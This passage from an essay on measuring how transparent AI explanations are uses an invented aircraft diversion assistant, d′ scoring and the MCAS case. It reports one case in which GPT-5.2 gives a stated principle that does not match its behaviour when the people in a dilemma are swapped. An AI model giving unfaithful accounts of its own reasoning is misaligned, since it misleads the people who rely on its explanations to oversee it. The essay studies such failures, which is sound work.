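The alternative is to give people something to do and see whether an explanation helps. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three kinds of evaluation, which would look like this for the diversion assistant:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests real users on their real work or a simpler version of it. Airline pilots would choose airports in a simulator, with and without the assistant's explanations.
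- **Human-grounded evaluation** tests people, who need not be experts, on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Students might read an explanation and predict which airport the assistant will recommend next, or say what would have to change for it to recommend Berlin.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. It measures a stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of rules in the model.

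Tests further down the list are cheaper, but they give weaker evidence about what happens in a cockpit. Doshi-Velez and Kim think a stand-in is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that it works. They also recommend comparing a system's explanations with ones written by people. An experienced airline dispatcher could explain the case for Hanover to one group of pilots, which would show how much a good explanation can achieve.

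In practice, researchers rarely test with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that only 128 of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability included a human study. Some of those papers may not have proposed an explanation for people to use. The search probably also missed some studies that described their participants in unusual terms, but it would have to have missed a great many for human studies to be common.

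To test an explanation, researchers need to state the task and compare the scores of people who have the explanation with those of people who don't. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call the difference in average score the "behavioral value" of the explanation. This difference comes close to measuring transparency for a stated purpose, but scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the system's inner workings.

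### A working definition

The following definition is an illustration, not an established standard. For a system *S*, a user *U* and a purpose *P*, list the questions about the workings of *S* that *U* must be able to answer to achieve *P*. Give each question a weight, *wᵢ*, for its importance to the purpose, so that the weights add up to 1. Then test how often users like *U* answer each question correctly with the disclosure, *aᵢ*, and without it, *bᵢ*. The transparency that the disclosure provides is

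*T* = Σ *wᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*).

A score of 0 means that users learned nothing they needed from the disclosure, and a negative score means that it left them worse informed. A thermostat would score close to 0 even though it isn't opaque, because people can already predict what it will do. Testers should therefore report how many questions users could answer after the disclosure as well as how much they improved.

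Brännström and colleagues sort the questions in their recruitment study into classes that would help in drawing up the list. A pilot might ask what the ranking takes into account (a question about the process), which forecast the software used tonight (a specific case), what would put Berlin first (a counterfactual), or how often the advice has been poor when a large airport closed (a statistical question). The last class concerns oversight and includes whether someone can take responsibility for a decision, given how it was reached.

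The tester marks users' answers against how the system works, so a false explanation lowers the score if it leads users to the wrong answers. The designers of a hand-written formula can supply the right answers, but for a neural network the tester may have to find them by changing the inputs and running the network again.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test much like this on the explanations that language models give for their own answers. A second model saw, for example, whether the first had diagnosed heart disease in one patient, and predicted its diagnosis for a similar patient. It did this with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers then divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

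*G* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₁ is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and *A*₀ is their accuracy without it. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, *G* would be 0.3, because the explanations had removed three-tenths of the errors. For the 18 models tested, *G* ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

Some explanations were much worse than this average. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A safety test should therefore report how often a disclosure misleads people, as well as the average gain. The predictors here were language models, and different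 explanations might mislead people.

### Scoring the pilot

The pilot diverting from Hamburg mainly needs to know whether the assistant's recommendation accounts for everything that matters on this flight. Pilots in effect answer this question when they accept or reject the recommendation. Suppose three groups of pilots judge a mix of correct and wrong recommendations. One group sees only the recommendations, another also sees which inputs the assistant used, and the third gets all of its weights, scores and intermediate calculations. The percentages in this table are invented.

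| What pilots see | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | |
| Recommendation and inputs used | 92% | 30% | 1.93 | +1.17 |
| Recommendation and full dump | 75% | 55% | 0.55 | −0.21 |

The share of recommendations that pilots judge correctly would be a poor measure here. If 90 in every 100 recommendations are right, pilots who see the inputs judge 89.8 correctly on average, slightly fewer than the 90 they would get by accepting everything without looking.

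The sensitivity index *d′*, which Tatasciore and colleagues used in their experiments on choosing a display, avoids this problem. It is based on a model in which each recommendation gives the pilot an impression of how sound it is. The impressions from correct recommendations form a bell curve, those from wrong ones form another curve lower on the scale, and the pilot accepts any recommendation that seems better than some cut-off. The index is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, someone with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell the two kinds apart.

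With *z* again converting each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, the values for the three groups are:

- Recommendation only: *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.70) = 1.282 − 0.524 = 0.76
- Inputs used: *z*(0.92) − *z*(0.30) = 1.405 − (−0.524) = 1.93
- Full dump: *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.55) = 0.674 − 0.126 = 0.55

The pilots who see the inputs notice that traffic is missing and become much better at spotting bad advice. The pilots given the data dump have the same information but can't find it in time, and they start rejecting good advice as well.

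The right cut-off depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for it. If 90% of the advice is right and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a pilot should reject a recommendation only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to come from bad advice as from good. If accepting bad advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the cut-off falls to one. An airline could make its pilots more cautious by telling them how much worse it is to accept bad advice, but *d′* should stay about the same.

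Other researchers have already applied signal detection theory, from which *d′* comes, to similar problems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses it to assess explanations in recommender systems, with a version of the index that does not assume bell curves.

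If a pilot in such a test rejects all ten wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate for them is 0 and *d′* is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which gives a rate of 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. A trial with 20 pilots per group, each judging ten correct and ten wrong recommendations, would easily detect the benefit of showing the inputs. A fall of 0.21 with the dump would be within the margin of error, so detecting it would require a larger sample.

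That trial would also give pilots far more bad advice than they would get in service. Pilots who notice that half the recommendations are wrong will probably check them more carefully than they would on an ordinary flight. Testers could mix a few bad recommendations in with many good ones, but they would then need many more pilots or much longer sessions.

### Scoring the investigator

An accident investigator trying to reconstruct why the assistant chose Hanover has different questions, and has months to answer them. The weights and shares of correct answers in this table are invented.

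| Investigator's question | Weight | No disclosure | Inputs used | Full dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data did the software have at the time? | 0.3 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Which factor put Hanover ahead of Berlin? | 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| What change would have put Berlin first? | 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Weighted total | | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.84 |

For the investigator, showing the inputs used gives a *T* of 0.19, and the dump gives 0.69. The dump is therefore by far the better disclosure for the investigator, although it made the pilots worse at their task. Which disclosure makes the assistant more transparent depends on the reader, as Buchholz would expect, because pilots and investigators have different goals. The airline can serve both by putting the inputs on the screen and the dump in the flight recorder.

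### Telling transparency from usefulness

A critic could say that this definition measures usefulness rather than transparency. If the screen showed that Hanover airport was full, the pilot would reject Hanover and *d′* would rise, but the pilot would know no more about the assistant than before.

Testers can use a control group to check whether an improvement comes from information about the system, and count it only if it does. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used an AI system's predictions to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that a LIME explanation picked out raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with how the AI system worked, perhaps because the highlighting made people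 read more carefully.

Testers can also ask pilots direct questions about the assistant, such as what it would recommend if thirty other flights were heading for Hanover. Pilots who have read only that Hanover is full have no basis for an answer.

Neither correct answers about the system nor better decisions are enough evidence alone. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula helped people predict its prices but made them worse at correcting a bad one. If the purpose is to catch errors, testers should require both.

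With these controls, the reply succeeds. The definition still makes transparency depend partly on usefulness, because the purpose determines which questions count. But a display that helps people without informing them about the system would not count as more transparent.

### Failures that the designer left off the list

MCAS is a harder case because questions based only on Boeing's purpose for the function would not have covered it. Leaving MCAS out of the manual therefore could not have lowered the score.

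One answer is to include some purposes in every list, whatever the designer intends the system to do. Operators should always be able to notice when the automation has failed and to take over from it. EASA's 2024 concept paper similarly has sections on managing errors and managing failures, separate from its section on operational explainability. For the 737 MAX, the list would have included the questions of what can move the stabiliser without the pilot's command and how to stop it, which pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have answered fully.

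"Failure" has to cover bad advice from working software as well as broken equipment. When the assistant recommends Hanover, the software is working as its designers intended, but the advice is bad. The standing purposes should therefore include recognising situations that the system does not handle well.

These questions should also apply to systems that seem to need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, that people have studied and validated well enough to trust. Boeing would probably have put MCAS in the same category. If the maker's confidence were enough for an exemption, nobody would have to answer the questions in cases where that confidence was misplaced.

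A good list of questions is not enough if the tester asks them in the wrong situations. Boeing's simulator tests left out the false sensor reading and the alarms it set off, so pilots might have given reassuring answers in the simulator and still not understood what was happening on the real flight. As Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, nobody can list every way a complex system may fail.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) partly solves this problem with a general task for cases where the speaker can't list the decisions a listener may face. The listener considers a range of possible situations and, for each, picks something to change to reverse a stated fact. The score depends on how often this works, with likelier situations counting more. For example, pilots could be asked what would stop the assistant from recommending Hanover. Anyone who answered "a queue of aircraft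 waiting to land" would be wrong, and the answer would reveal a dangerous misunderstanding even if the tester hadn't thought of the night Hamburg closed.

Standing purposes therefore answer the objection when a designer has defined the purpose too narrowly, as with MCAS. They do not protect against a failure that neither the designer nor the tester imagined, although a general task of this kind may expose some of the misunderstandings that would make such a failure worse.

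### Comparing scores for different purposes

The investigator's score of 0.69 is a weighted share of correct answers, while the pilots' gain of 1.17 is in standard deviations, so the higher number does not mean that the assistant was more transparent to the pilots.

Dividing each improvement by the largest one possible, as Mayne and colleagues do, gives a common scale, but a score on it can change with the mixture of cases in the test. The dump scores 0.81 for the investigator. For the pilots, the score can be based on the share of recommendations they judge correctly, despite that measure's faults. If half of the advice in the test is wrong, showing the inputs raises this share from 60% to 81%, which gives a score of about 0.53. If only a tenth of the advice is wrong, the share rises from 84% to 89.8% and the score is 0.36, even though the pilots and the display are the same and the pilots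 accept the same percentages of good and bad advice.

Guo and colleagues suggest a more principled maximum, based on how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the available information. This would help a designer see, before recruiting pilots, whether a task left any room for improvement. In another experiment they reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what people could already work out and hardly improved their accuracy.

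The ideal decision-maker already knows how likely the advice is to be right in every situation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for this decision-maker, who already has both. A warning that the assistant ignores traffic would also add nothing, though it could be very useful to a pilot. The ideal performance can show how much better pilots might do, but it does not make a one-point improvement for a pilot equivalent to one for an investigator.

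Doshi-Velez and Kim propose collecting results for many tasks and methods in one large table, then looking for patterns. These patterns could show when a result for one purpose is likely to hold for another. For example, quick decisions about a single case might need similar explanations in hospitals and in cockpits. They admit that the table would be expensive, because each cell would require a realistic experiment.

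Attempts to put the scores for different purposes on a common scale do not succeed, but this is a minor problem. A regulator can still set a minimum score for each purpose, so that a high score for investigators cannot make up for a low one for pilots. IEEE 7001 already keeps a separate scale for each audience. Without a common scale, the regulator cannot produce a simple overall ranking like the one in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because one assistant is clearly more transparent than another only if it scores at least as high for every purpose and higher for at least one.

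### Gaming the test

A company could raise its score without helping anyone understand the system. It could compare its display with an unusually bare screen, give the most weight to questions that pilots can answer from the display, or coach the pilots on the cases in the test.

A test of transparency could also use language models instead of pilots, which would be much cheaper. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which a language model reads explanations of a text classifier and then predicts its output for new texts. They chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on about half of them. A language model that ignored the explanations and always gave the correct label would therefore score about 0.5. On several sets of texts, language models scored above 0.7 when they had seen only the task and the names of the categories.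 They must have correctly guessed at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation.

Adding explanations made little difference, even when their quality varied greatly. For a classifier that labelled people as dentists, physicians or surgeons, one method described the concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" and another used words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", but both received the same average score.

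Researchers had replaced category names with labels such as "Class 1" to prevent guessing. Poché and colleagues then tested a sham explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It gave the language model no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than every real method. A manual for the diversion assistant could similarly score well by listing the recommendations for the exact situations in the test.

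Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and adding a sham explanation that gives away the answers to see whether it scores well. For the diversion assistant, an independent tester could also choose the weights and the comparison screen, recruit pilots with only the normal training, and keep the cases secret. These precautions make cheating harder, but a company can still learn from earlier tests what the next one is likely to contain.

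Counting disclosed items is easier to game than a test with new cases, because a company can gain points by publishing documents that nobody reads. Coaching pilots for such a test is much less of a problem, because to prepare them to recognise bad advice in situations they had never seen, the company would have to teach them what the assistant takes into account and what it ignores.
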